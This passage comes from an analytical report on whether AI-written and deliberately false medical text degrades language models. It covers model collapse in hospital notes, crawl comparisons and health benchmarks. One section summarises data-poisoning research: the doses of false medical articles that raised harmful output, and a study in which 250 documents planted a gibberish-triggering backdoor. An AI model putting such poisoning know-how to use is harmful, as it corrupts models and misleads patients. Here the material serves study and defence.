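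That is reassuring about total collapse but not about rare diseases. With 10,000 notes per round, it would take thousands of rounds for every note to describe one condition, but a disease that appears in 1 note in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being lost in the first sample. Schaeffer and colleagues expect that average error will not rise catastrophically but that models will lose some rare cases, and they don't know how many or how quickly.

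Schaeffer is also the second author of the accumulation paper, so the review is partly a defence of his own work. Its main criticism of the early experiments is still sound, because developers do not discard all earlier web data after training each model.

### Choosing which output to keep

The results so far mostly assume that all model output enters the next dataset. In practice, people delete some of it, correct some of it, and share some of it more widely. This selection can improve a dataset or make it worse.

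Suppose a share e of AI-written health pages contain a serious error. A reviewer approves a share g of the good pages and a share b of the bad ones. After review, the share with errors is:

eb / (eb + (1 − e)g)

An imperfect reviewer can greatly reduce the share of bad pages. If 10% of the pages are bad, and the reviewer approves 90% of the good pages and 20% of the bad ones, only 2.4% of the approved pages are bad. But if the reviewer approves good and bad pages at the same rate, the share stays at 10%. This could easily happen when a model checks its own work, because the errors that led it to write a false claim may also lead it to approve that claim.

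The reviewer must also recognise unusual cases. A reviewer who approves every typical description of a heart attack but rejects half of the atypical ones as errors would roughly halve the share of atypical descriptions each round. If each model learned only from the approved text, that share would fall to about a thousandth of its original level after ten rounds. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a recent result that biased sample selection can speed up collapse in this way.

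Readers also select text by sharing and linking to it. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) lists a paper titled "Self-consuming generative models with curated data provably optimize human preferences". Readers may not prefer accurate text. If an accurate page and a falsely reassuring one start out equally common, and readers pass on the reassuring one twice as often in each round, it will be 32 times as common as the accurate one after five rounds.

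Verification can supply information that the model lacks, such as a test result or a doctor's knowledge of a patient, which makes it more powerful than adding more unverified output. How well it works at scale was less clear in 2024, when Dohmatob and colleagues reviewed the filtering methods and wrote that their effectiveness had not yet been rigorously studied.

### How well the assumptions fit health text

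Accumulation fits public health text much better than replacement. Old medical pages and journal articles mostly stay online, and developers can keep earlier crawls even when a website disappears. Replacement is more plausible for a small fine-tuning set, which a company might regenerate with its latest model.

People also keep writing, so the condition in Turgeman and Tirer's theorem probably holds for medicine as a whole, but it may not hold for every disease. If nobody has published a human-written page about a rare metabolic disorder for five years, continuing human-written articles about diabetes do nothing to correct errors about that disorder. Researchers therefore need to measure the human share for each subject.

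The many models that contribute text to the web are likely to share some misconceptions, because they were trained on much of the same text and some were trained on each other's output. Independent errors should average out across models, but shared errors behave more like the consistent mistakes in the strong-collapse formula.

People select which AI-written health content to keep, but their standards vary. A hospital may have a doctor check every page, while a supplement seller keeps whatever sells. A realistic assumption about health publishers lies between careful review by all of them and no checking at all.

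The main theorems above also assume a fixed truth, but medical advice changes. Suppose experts lower a blood-pressure target from 140 to 130, but 80% of the pages in a dataset still give the old figure. A regression model would predict 138. A language model would probably repeat 140 most of the time, unless it had learned to give more weight to recent pages.

The old pages that preserve information about rare diseases can also preserve outdated advice. A developer who trained only on text from before ChatGPT would avoid nearly all AI-written pages but miss every later correction. Publication dates only partly separate outdated advice from current advice, because a new AI-written page can repeat old advice.

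## Experiments that trained models on AI-written or false medical text

The theory doesn't show how quickly a model would lose rare cases in practice, because its examples are much simpler than a clinical note. Researchers have tested for this loss with real hospital documents by training each model on text that the previous one wrote. Others have studied the effect of deliberately false medical text by mixing a little of it into a large training corpus.

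### Four generations of hospital notes

Hongyu He and colleagues, based mainly at the National University of Singapore, ran the hospital test in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. They were concerned that hospitals would train new models on records written partly with AI tools. In the 2024 figures they cite, 31.5% of US hospitals already used generative AI in clinical work and another 24.7% planned to start soon.

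The researchers fine-tuned a model on real documents and had it write the same number of new ones. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on only those AI-written documents and had it write the next set, repeating this through the fourth generation. Because every generation started from a fresh copy, any decline had to come from the text, not from training one model for too long.

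The team used GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, on 216,307 chest X-ray reports from a Boston hospital and on 790 notes from several specialties. It used Qwen3-8B, a newer model with 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 records of glaucoma patients in Beijing. The table gives the results for the 790 notes.

| Generation | Different words in the text | Different medical terms | Perplexity on real notes |
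|---|---|---|---|
| Real notes | 18,970 | 656 | 17 |
| 1 | 18,258 | 464 | 81 |
| 2 | 10,988 | 379 | 214 |
| 3 | 7,494 | 303 | 440 |
| 4 | 5,850 | 222 | 787 |

Perplexity on real notes rose from about 17 to 787, where a perplexity of 17 means that predicting each word is, on average, as hard as picking from 17 equally likely words.

The first drop in medical terms, from 656 to 464, is partly because the first AI-written set was shorter than the set of real notes. The paper also gives the ratio of different words to total words, which implies that the real notes contained about 447,000 words and the first AI-written set about 260,000. A shorter collection usually contains fewer different terms. Length can't explain the later fall to 222, because the later sets were slightly longer than the first AI-written set.

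### Why rare findings vanished so quickly

By the fourth generation, masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the team's sample of X-ray reports, while pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and enlarged hearts remained. The vocabulary fell from 12,078 words to about 200, and 95% of the reports followed one narrow template.

Chance omissions, like those in the earlier example of 10,000 notes, would not cause this. Each model wrote about as many reports as the original collection contained, so a finding present in 1 of every 1,000 reports should still have appeared about 200 times in each round.

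The team's settings for generating the text are a more likely cause. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and software then picks one. The team set the "temperature" to 0.7, which shifts probability from unlikely words to likely ones. It also limited each choice to the most likely words that together made up 95% of the probability, with a maximum of 50 words.

Suppose real reports continue a certain phrase with "normal" 75% of the time and with each of ten abnormal findings 2.5% of the time. Even if a model learned these frequencies perfectly, a temperature of 0.7 would make it write "normal" about 93% of the time. The 95% limit would then rule out six of the ten findings and leave the other four with a combined share of about 3%. A model trained on that text and run with the same settings would write abnormal findings even less often.

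Developers often use settings like these, so the effect could also occur outside the laboratory. A hospital could weaken the effect by changing the settings when it generates training text, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss would remain.

### More words, less medicine

The vocabulary of the glaucoma records more than tripled, from 11,195 words to 37,456, but the new words were mostly irrelevant to medicine. A standard measure of variety would have shown this as an improvement. Terms for the types of glaucoma, which doctors need to choose a treatment, became 78.5% less frequent. Drug names such as timolol and latanoprost also became less common.

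The two experiments differ in more than model size, so they don't show that small models lose words and large ones gain them. The team generated the glaucoma records with a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse a word and so more likely to choose unusual ones. The settings listed for the GPT-2 X-ray reports include no such penalty. The two experiments also used different kinds of documents.

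In another test, the team gave a medium-sized version of GPT-2 each patient's diagnoses and medications and had it write discharge instructions. Useful advice, such as when to take a medicine or which symptoms need urgent care, fell from 7.89 to 1.18 phrases per 1,000 words. The share of the patient's own medications mentioned in the text fell by 69%. Giving the model information about a real patient therefore did not prevent the decline, at least in a model of this size.

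### X-ray reports that reassure too often

The team's most alarming figure comes from an experiment with R2GenGPT, a system that writes reports from chest X-rays. Each generation of the model received the same 9,781 real images but learned to describe them from the previous generation's reports.

The rate of false reassurance, in which a report listed no acute findings although the X-ray showed a critical abnormality, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Almost every report was unique at the start, but fewer than 1% were by the end. The system left out real findings more often but did not invent them more often. A busy doctor may find omissions harder to notice than invented findings.

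Some of the detailed results conflict. The system's detection of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, fell from 82% to 30% by one count, but its reports of pneumothorax rose from 34.2% to 95.2% by another. The second count may have included sentences such as "no pneumothorax". The share of reports that the team classed as normal also ended at 95.2%, as would be expected if nearly every report contained the same reassuring sentence.

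The system generated its reports with beam search, as the models in the Nature experiment did, and this may have exaggerated the rise in false reassurance.

### What doctors had to rewrite

Two doctors edited 100 AI-written discharge summaries until they were clinically acceptable. The summaries covered 25 patients, with one summary per patient from each of four model generations. The doctors did not know which generation each summary came from.

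The doctors changed 56.8% of the text from the model trained on human-written summaries and 65.4% of the text from the model after one round of training on AI text. For models trained for two and three rounds, they changed 87.6% on average and kept less than 22% of what the AI had written. With only 25 patients, the first increase could be due to chance, but the later increase is too large to be explained that way.

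Even the best model in this test wrote draft summaries that needed more than half their text changed. Few hospitals would keep such a tool, and if doctors did make those changes, the corrected summaries would enter the record. The experiment instead trained the next model on the uncorrected drafts.

### Three remedies

The team tested three ways to slow the decline, again using GPT-2 but only 5,000 X-ray reports. The first model had a perplexity of about 5.4 on real reports, judging by the increases the paper gives. The table shows the perplexity after four generations.

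| Text used to train each generation | Perplexity on real reports |
|---|---|
| 5,000 AI-written reports | 211.5 |
| AI-written reports only, increasing to 25,000 | 346.6 |
| 25% real reports, 75% AI-written | 8.2 |
| The same mixture, filtered for quality | 8.1 |
| 50% real reports | 6.8 |
| 75% real reports | 6.2 |

Hongyu He and colleagues suggest that at least 50% to 75% of the training text may need to be real. Measured by perplexity, 25% real text already gave most of the benefit. But the models trained on 25% real reports used only 43 different words in the text they wrote, fewer than the 62 used by models trained on AI text alone. A model can evidently predict varied reports fairly well and still write almost identical ones. The generation settings would have this effect if most of the training reports followed one template.

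Generating more AI reports did not prevent the models' decline. The team concludes that the extra volume sped it up, but the evidence for this is weak. The spread around the 211.5 figure was almost as large as the figure itself, and the larger collections did slightly better on other measures, with 84 different words instead of 62 and 30 medical terms instead of 18.

For the filtered mixture, the team kept the AI-written reports that most resembled real ones and favoured unusual real reports. This raised the vocabulary from 43 words to 93 and the density of medical terms from 49% to 65% of its original level. Either step could have produced the gain. A hospital could use this method only if it knew which reports were real, which is one reason the team wants permanent tags on AI-written text.

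The team did not test accumulation. Even its growing collections contained only the latest model's output.

### A worst case for hospitals

These results show that a model can lose clinically important information within a few rounds, but not that this is likely to happen in hospitals. The main experiments removed every real document after the start, whereas hospitals keep their old records. Several used a model from 2019, and the one on mixed notes had only 632 training documents. For the X-ray reports, GPT-2 received only the heading "Findings:" and made up the rest, so its reports could not be checked against any patient's test results.

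Hospital notes also differ from web pages. A note describes one patient and is often valuable for an unusual detail, while a web page describes a condition in general and may be one of many versions by different people. The speed of the decline in X-ray reports therefore can't be used to predict what will happen to a chatbot trained on a web crawl.

A larger study found milder effects, though its test was also less severe. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters reword 4.6 million hospital notes, then trained separate programs on either the human notes or the reworded ones.

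The reworded notes worked about as well as the originals for predicting deaths in hospital and readmissions, but scored 4% to 10% lower for assigning detailed diagnosis codes. In a small check of long notes, one model kept only 31% of the facts and another kept 72%. Rewording a note in short pieces preserved more facts but also introduced more errors, because the model could not use information from the rest of the note.

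Adding reworded notes to human ones helped most with rare codes. For 391 codes that each appeared only ten times in the collection, the F1 score rose from 0.036 to 0.104. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a program misses correct codes or assigns wrong ones, so even the higher score is poor. Part of the gain may come from showing the program each rare case more than once. The reworded notes also kept the codes that the hospital had assigned to real patients, so they included information that did not come from the AI.

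When the researchers had the models reword their own output five times, predictions of readmission stayed stable and diagnosis coding gradually worsened. They never retrained the models that did the rewording, so their result can't rule out the faster decline in the Singapore experiment. It does show that AI-written clinical text can be useful when it is tied to real patients and added to human notes.

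*Clinical Model Autophagy* (Shih, 2026), a viewpoint article without new data, proposes a name for model collapse in hospitals and describes how it could harm a patient. In this scenario, a future model copies the correct measurement from a cancer scan but describes a growing tumour as normal tissue activity. Shih calls the scenario speculative and says that nobody has observed it at scale. The argument relies heavily on the Singapore experiment, so it isn't independent support for that experiment's findings. Shih also treats collapse as the inevitable result of training on AI text, which the theory of accumulation contradicts.

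### False medical articles in a training corpus

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied deliberate attempts to teach a model falsehoods, whereas none of the AI text in the experiments above was deliberately false. They replaced a small part of The Pile, an open collection of text that developers have often used to train language models, with false medical articles. They then compared models trained on the altered collection with models trained on the original.

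According to TechSpot, the team chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and first tested replacement rates of 0.5% and 1%. The altered models produced more harmful text about the targeted topics and about other medical subjects. According to NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, one of the false claims was that surgeons can safely open the skull without anaesthesia.

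The team then tried much smaller amounts. In the smallest test, it replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with false text about vaccines. This took 2,000 articles and led to "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content", according to a passage Tangermann quotes in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*.

These models were small by current standards. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so 100 billion tokens would suit a model with roughly 5 billion parameters. The team projected its figures for Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, and did not test them.

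TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information at the 0.001% level. This is the total error rate, not the increase that the false articles caused. The 4.8% is probably an increase in percentage points, for example from about 2.5% of answers to just over 7%. To detect a proportional rise of that size, from about 6.9% to 7.2%, the team would have had to grade tens of thousands of answers.

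The statistical evidence of an effect at the lowest dose is modest. Carew, a doctor who summarised the study, gives a p-value of 0.038, meaning a difference at least this large would occur about 4% of the time if the false text had no effect. The headline on Tangermann's article, which says that the whole model "becomes compromised", is an overstatement, since most of the model's answers at this dose contained no reported error.

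The altered models did as well as the others on five standard medical benchmarks. These tests can miss a problem that affects only certain topics or appears only when a model writes freely. Models this small may also score too low on medical exams for their scores to fall much further. Larger models might show a drop, but a developer still couldn't tell from exam scores alone whether a model was reliable about a particular vaccine or drug.

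According to an account of the study by Amplyfi, a market-intelligence software company, 27.4% of the medical concepts in The Pile came from parts that the researchers considered vulnerable to false text, such as Common Crawl. Removing those parts would not remove every false claim, because the better-checked parts can also contain invented references and retracted findings, as the earlier evidence on journals shows.

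### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues also built software to catch the false answers. It uses a knowledge graph, a network of medical facts in which each link joins two concepts, such as a drug and the disease it treats. The software breaks an answer into statements of this kind, looks for each one in the graph and flags the answer if it finds no match.

The check caught 91.9% of the harmful content and had an F1 score of 85.7%. These figures imply that about 80% of its flags were correct, but that share could be much lower in ordinary use. If half of the test passages were harmful, the check wrongly flagged about 23% of the sound ones. At that rate, if only 7% of a chatbot's answers were harmful, roughly three out of four flags would be false alarms.

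Checking text against a knowledge graph can identify false claims without any record of who wrote them, which a detector of AI-written text can't do. The check should flag an answer about the invented disease bixonimania, because no sound medical graph would include the disease. But it would also flag a correct answer about a new treatment until someone updated the graph. Advice that depends on context, such as whether to try weight loss before testosterone, is hard to check this way.

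The check works on the answers without changing the model. Attempts to repair the model were less successful. Changing the instructions, letting the model consult documents and training it further on example answers did not undo the damage.

### Does the number or the share matter?

In projecting the result to Llama 2, the team assumed that the effect of false text depends on its share of the training data. Llama 2 trained on 2 trillion tokens, 20 times as many as the models in the vaccine test, so the team multiplied 2,000 articles by 20 to get 40,000. If the effect depends on the number of articles instead, 2,000 might be enough for a model of any size.

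Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether one kind of attack needs more bad documents when models and their training sets are larger. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and put 100, 250 or 500 bad documents into each training set. The documents were meant to teach a model to produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain trigger phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training tokens.

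In fine-tuning, the number of bad examples also largely determined whether an attack worked, even when Souly and colleagues increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026) applies this finding to medicine and argues that a few hundred bad samples could compromise a system trained on millions. This may be true of hidden triggers, because nothing in the clean text gives a trigger phrase another meaning. It doesn't follow for ordinary false claims, such as a false statement about a common vaccine, because the clean text contains many true statements that contradict them.

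A smaller experiment suggests that false facts are harder to teach. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 40 false facts and varied the number of documents about each. The model accepted the facts 8% of the time with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. The gains from repetition diminished quickly, even though the training included no clean text contradicting the false facts.

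For health, the share of false pages on a particular subject may therefore matter more than their total number or their share of the whole corpus. The Pile contains more than 14 million references to the team's 60 medical topics, or about 233,000 per topic on average. Adding 250 false articles would hardly change the balance on an average topic, but they would make up a third of the articles on a rare disease that had only 500 sound ones. Data voids made planted claims so effective in search, and a shortage of sound articles could have a similar effect in training, but no experiment described here tests this.

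Counting how often a model repeats a false claim can also miss some of the harm. The models in *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) learned a false number of charges for deliberately lit fires, 183 instead of the true 24. After further training, they gave the false number in only 3 of 48 replies, down from 22. But they still treated the number as large, and judgements based on their answers, such as whether the number was above 50, were wrong in 86 of 96 cases, up from 78.

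Most of that error had another cause, since models trained on neutral text were also wrong in 68 of 96 cases. The remaining difference is still a concern for medicine, because a model that no longer repeats a false dose might continue to treat a dangerous amount as normal. Searching its answers for the false dose would not detect this problem.

### The mixture on the web

The hospital experiments trained models almost entirely on AI text that was not meant to be false, while the vaccine experiment added entirely false text that made up only 0.001% of the corpus. Health pages on the web probably fall between these two cases. Perhaps a quarter of crawled pages are AI-written, an unknown share of those contain errors, and most of their publishers mainly want to attract customers rather than mislead a model.

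Among the training sets tested, the one with 75% real and 25% AI-written X-ray reports is closest to a web crawl in its overall share of AI text. After four generations, the perplexity of the model trained on this mixture had risen only from about 5.4 to 6.2. That is mildly reassuring about average performance, but it is little evidence about uncommon medical conditions, for which the AI-written share of web text could be much higher or lower than 25%.

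A more direct test would train two models on the health pages from one recent crawl. One would learn from the pages unchanged. For the other, researchers would replace the AI-written pages with human-written pages on the same subjects, keeping the amount of training text equal. They could then compare the models' answers about common and rare diseases. The main difficulty would be finding enough recent human-written pages about rare diseases.

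## Whether newer crawls and newer models show damage

No published study appears to have run that direct comparison. A rougher test is to compare models trained on crawls from different years, since a 2021 crawl contains very little AI-written text and a 2024 crawl contains a noticeable amount. If ordinary contamination were already doing serious harm, a model trained on the 2024 crawl should score worse than an otherwise identical model trained on the 2021 crawl.

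### The same model on crawls of different dates

In 2024, Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, compared 96 crawls from Common Crawl while building FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token training corpus drawn from them. For each crawl, its team trained two models with 1.8 billion parameters on random samples of 27 billion tokens. Some crawls produced much better models than others, and the last few, from after ChatGPT's release, did well.

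The team wondered whether AI text was part of the reason. They knew of no foolproof way to detect it, so they counted seven phrases that ChatGPT often used, including "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model". The frequency of these phrases was about the same in every crawl until spring 2023, then rose steeply. The team concluded that AI text at least "does not seem to drastically harm" the newest crawl, but warned that the result might differ for much larger training runs.

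The phrase count shows that AI text was increasing but not how much there was. The team looked at changes in the most common web addresses and at leaked test questions, but never found out why some crawls were better than others. These unexplained differences could easily hide a small loss caused by AI text.

In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a larger model, with 6 billion parameters. They trained it on crawls in date order up to 2021, then ran the final phase of training, about 126 billion tokens, once with pages from 2021 and once with pages from 2024. The version trained on the 2024 pages averaged 73.2% on a set of general tests, compared with 71.7% for the other version. The team attributes the gain to better data in the later crawls. However, this is a single comparison, and both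 versions had already done most of their training on crawls made before ChatGPT.

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) ran the most recent repeat in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*. They trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of three web corpora that together cover 2013 to 2025. In the two corpora that extend past 2022, scores from an AI-text detector were flat until ChatGPT's release and then rose sharply, as did the frequency of four of Hugging Face's phrases. Both corpora had already been quality-filtered, so the filters had not kept the AI text out.

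Thomas and colleagues tested every model on text from every year. They measured loss, the logarithm of perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. Models did best on text from years close to their own, and loss rose more when models trained on old text were tested on new text than in the reverse case. The same asymmetry appeared in the corpus that ends in 2022, so AI text can't be the main cause.

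This measure would not reveal a year of generally bad data. To make the years comparable, the team subtracted the loss of the model trained on the test year itself:

excess loss = loss of a model trained on year s and tested on year t − loss of a model trained on year t and tested on year t

A model tested on its own year always gets an excess loss of zero, however poor that year's text is.

In another experiment, Thomas and colleagues trained some models on all FineWeb text up to a given date and others on only the five years of text before that date. The models trained on recent text were usually better at predicting the following year's web pages and PubMed records, but neither group was clearly better at predicting physics and computer science papers from the online archive arXiv. When they gave the models a little extra training on PubMed text from a single year, the most recent year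 always worked best.

These results are less reassuring because the test text is not free of AI writing. By December 2025, 68% of biomedical abstracts showed signs of AI editing, according to the word counts described earlier. A model that has learned a chatbot's writing habits will predict such abstracts more easily, so contamination in both the training and test text could look like an improvement. Testing the same models on new abstracts known to be written without AI would remove this problem.

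A model trained on a newer crawl may also do better just because the crawl's subjects match the test. *Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, an earlier study of 28 models, found that a time gap between training and test text lowers performance and that fine-tuning does not make up for it. The benefit of fresher pages could therefore outweigh some harm from AI text.

### A small dose so far

The crawls in the first two comparisons contained much less AI text than the web does now. The growth rates that Visokay and colleagues estimated imply that about 7% of crawled pages were AI-written in early 2024, compared with 23.6% in August 2026. In the strong-collapse formula, that increase would make the floor on the error about 11 times higher. The formula describes regression, not chatbots, but it illustrates why a good result from a 2024 crawl is weak evidence about a 2026 crawl.

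There is fairly strong evidence that newer crawls, up to 2024, do no obvious harm to models' general skills. For medicine, the only direct evidence comes from testing how well models predict the wording of PubMed records, which a model can do well without knowing which treatment a patient needs.

### Synthetic text that developers choose

Many developers now deliberately add AI-written text, which they call synthetic data, to their training corpora. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper from a company that sells data curation, divides this data into two types. In source rephrasing, a model rewrites an existing document. In the generator-driven approach, a model writes a new document largely from what it learned in training.

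Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, compared both types in a study of more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. They had a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rewrite Common Crawl pages as polished prose or as questions and answers, and write textbook chapters on topics taken from the crawl. They then trained models on different mixtures and measured the models' average loss on a varied set of English texts.

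| Training text | Result compared with unfiltered web text alone |
|---|---|
| Only rewritten pages | No faster, and projected to be worse for larger models |
| One-third rewritten pages, two-thirds web text | Reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster in large training runs |
| Only textbooks | Notably worse |
| Two-thirds textbooks, one-third web text | Worse |
| One-third textbooks, two-thirds web text | Better after about 20 billion tokens, with a smaller advantage for larger models |

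Kang and colleagues found no sign of model collapse from rewritten pages at the scales they studied. The textbook mixtures did show patterns that the theory of model collapse predicts, although each model trained on synthetic text only once and its output was not used to train a successor. This contrast is consistent with the difference between reworded notes and AI summaries in the hospital-record experiment described earlier.

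Health pages on the web include both types. A doctor who asks a chatbot to tidy up a leaflet produces something like a rewritten page. A clinic that asks for "600 words on tiredness in men" gets something closer to the textbooks, because the chatbot supplies the content. No estimate of AI-written health text separates the two types.

In the study, the developers also knew exactly which text was synthetic and could reduce its share when a mixture did badly, which someone training on a web crawl usually can't do. The comparison with unfiltered web text also gave the synthetic data an advantage, because unfiltered text includes a lot of spam and menus that a rewriting model would clean up.

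Ordinary web text had the widest vocabulary of all the training sets, and words that were frequent in the tests but rare or missing in the training text raised the loss. This matters for uncommon diseases, because a chatbot asked for a general health article would seldom name an unusual enzyme disorder. But mixtures that included synthetic text, with its narrower vocabulary, often did better than web text alone, so vocabulary did not decide the overall result.

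Small models can learn entirely from synthetic text. *It's All Training* (2026) reports a 600-million-parameter model trained only on a designed synthetic corpus. The developers also trained two otherwise identical models, one on English Wikipedia and one on educational PDFs, and gave both some extra training in answering questions. The synthetic-text model beat them by 16 to 17 percentage points on multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 points on open-ended ones.

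That result rules out the idea that AI authorship alone ruins a training corpus. It is weaker evidence about how synthetic text compares with good human text. The synthetic corpus included instructions and answer formats throughout, while the other two models were trained on these only at the end. The Wikipedia model was also trained on the same 9 billion tokens about 17 times. Both comparison models scored no better than chance on a standard exam covering many academic subjects, so the comparison was between very limited models.

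Synthetic text could also raise scores by copying test questions into the training data. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) checked its own rewritten pages for this. In the worst case, 5,991 of about 10.5 million generated documents (0.057%) shared a ten-word run with a test question. Direct copying was rare, but the check would miss paraphrased questions.

### Medical scores across model generations

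AI models' scores on medical tests have risen while AI text has spread. The main series comes from HealthBench, the OpenAI test that supplied the questions for the September audit of AI Overviews. The scores below come from *LLM Evaluation on HealthBench (test)* (2026) and *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)* (2026), two pages on Wizwand, a site that collects test results. HealthBench Professional is a newer test, and its scores can't be compared with those from HealthBench.

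| OpenAI model | HealthBench | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0 | not listed |
| GPT-5 | 62.6 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | not listed | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | not listed | 48.1 |

The jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 is large, but the change from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 is less than two points on 525 cases, which could be due to chance. Worse data, a harder test, or a change in what OpenAI was trying to improve would explain a plateau equally well.

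OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) announced further progress with GPT-5.5 Instant, including better recognition of when someone needs urgent care. OpenAI credits advances in its models and doctor-led evaluation. Working with doctors to improve answers may raise a company's health scores even if the web text its models use is getting worse.

Other changes also move these scores by more than contamination plausibly would. On the original HealthBench, three sizes of the same model generation, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1, scored 33.9, 39.7 and 47.0. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59, nearly 11 points above the basic GPT-5.4. Readers therefore couldn't tell from this table if bad training text had lowered GPT-5.4's score by two points.

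A model's rank can also depend on the scoring method. The Wizwand page for the original test also lists results under another method, Qworld. Qwen3-30B, an open model, ranks sixth by the HealthBench score and second by the Qworld score.

Researchers at NYU Langone found that the general chatbots GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed two products made for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. This result would be surprising if training on the open web had badly damaged the general models' medical knowledge. But EMARKETER cautions that these models' training data include medical exams and that OpenAI created the HealthBench benchmark. The medical products may also run on language models trained on much the same web text, in which case the comparison can't isolate the effect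 of that text.

### Rare diseases and new guidance

An overall score can hide a serious loss in a small group of questions. If 3% of a 525-case test, or about 16 cases, concern rare diseases, and a model's score on them drops from 50 to 30, the overall score falls by only 0.6 points. None of the scores above separates rare diseases from common ones, or long-settled advice from advice that changed last year.

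No study described here compares how models trained on older and newer crawls answer either group of medical questions. Thomas and colleagues tested models on 4,067 biomedical questions dated from 2014 to 2025, but they supplied passages containing the evidence with each question, so the test measured reading comprehension rather than what the models had learned from the web. Their PubMed tasks, such as summarising an abstract in 50 words, did not require knowledge of current treatment advice either.

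The closest substitute is a general test by Fabre and colleagues, who wrote questions about 7,167 facts that change over time, such as who coaches a basketball team, and asked models for the answer that was correct in a given year. Their ordinary model, trained on shuffled crawls from 2020 to 2024, did best on facts from about 2015 and 2020 but was close to guessing on facts from 2024. Open models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI also did worse on recent facts.

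The team attributes this to older facts recurring in successive crawls, while recent ones have had little time to accumulate. A second model, which they trained on the crawls in date order, did best on recent years but forgot some older facts. The 2023 and 2024 crawls already contained AI text, but the model could still learn new facts from them. At that level of contamination, shuffling the crawls evidently did more than AI text to keep knowledge out of date.

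A chatbot can give outdated medical advice even if its training text contains no AI-written pages. To attribute outdated answers to those pages, a researcher would first have to measure how outdated the answers are from a model trained without them.

The same model did poorly on obscure subjects. Fabre and colleagues scored its answers about 2024 from 0 to 1 by how closely their wording matched the correct answer. It scored about 0.4 on the most popular tenth of subjects and between 0.10 and 0.15 on the less popular half. Even that half was not very obscure, because the team had kept only the fifth of subjects with the most Wikipedia readers, and sports and awards dominated the questions. The readership cutoff would probably have excluded many rare diseases. A model that starts with little knowledge of obscure subjects has little of it to lose, so an experiment on small models could miss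 damage that would show up in a larger one.

### Are the models becoming more alike?

Less varied training text might make the answers of different companies' models more similar well before it made them less accurate. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models already give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, and that this threatens human creativity in the long term.

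Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that the evidence that models' answers converge was weaker than it looked. The original study counted two answers as converging if their similarity score was above 0.8, and used answers to unrelated requests as its baseline. But answers to the same request share a subject, so two answers about back pain can have much of their vocabulary in common even if one recommends exercise and the other surgery. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request scored above 0.8.

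The original study's pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so the better baseline explains only part of the similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the effect is real. Neither study gives a trend over time, which is needed to link similarity to the growth of AI text on the web.

Even a clear trend toward more similar models could have two causes. Companies train on overlapping web text, which increasingly includes one another's output, and they tune their models in similar ways, using example answers and ratings that reward a particular kind of helpful reply. Researchers could separate these causes by comparing models before and after tuning. Shared text would be the more likely cause if the untuned models were already growing more alike. Similarity that appeared only after tuning would be weak evidence of contamination.

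Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, which is weak evidence that tuning explains the missing variety. A model that had never learned about a fifth treatment for back pain could not name it however someone phrased the request, so at least some of the missing variety is still in the models. This is encouraging for common conditions, where a patient can ask for more options, but it may not apply to a rare disease that has dropped out of the training text.

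### What a decisive test would need

A decisive study would train identical models on corpora that differ only in their AI-written health text. The design suggested earlier, which replaces AI-written pages with recent human ones, may be impractical for rare diseases.

It would be easier to work in the other direction, starting with health pages from before ChatGPT and having several chatbots write replacements. *TiC-LM* (2025) provides a suitable source, with Common Crawl text sorted into 114 releases from May 2013 to July 2024. The chatbots would produce one set of replacements by editing the original pages and another by writing new pages from the titles alone. Researchers could replace 10%, 25% or 50% of the pages on each disease, keeping the subject, length and number of pages the same. The replacements could not include medical advice newer than the original pages, so researchers might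 have to check a sample by hand.

The test questions would need to cover diseases with many, few and very few web pages, along with guidance that changed shortly before the crawl ended. Doctors would have to write new questions, since models may have seen the old ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 50% to 45%, the study would need roughly 1,600 questions for each group of diseases, about three times as many as HealthBench Professional has in total. It would need fewer if it compared the models question by question.

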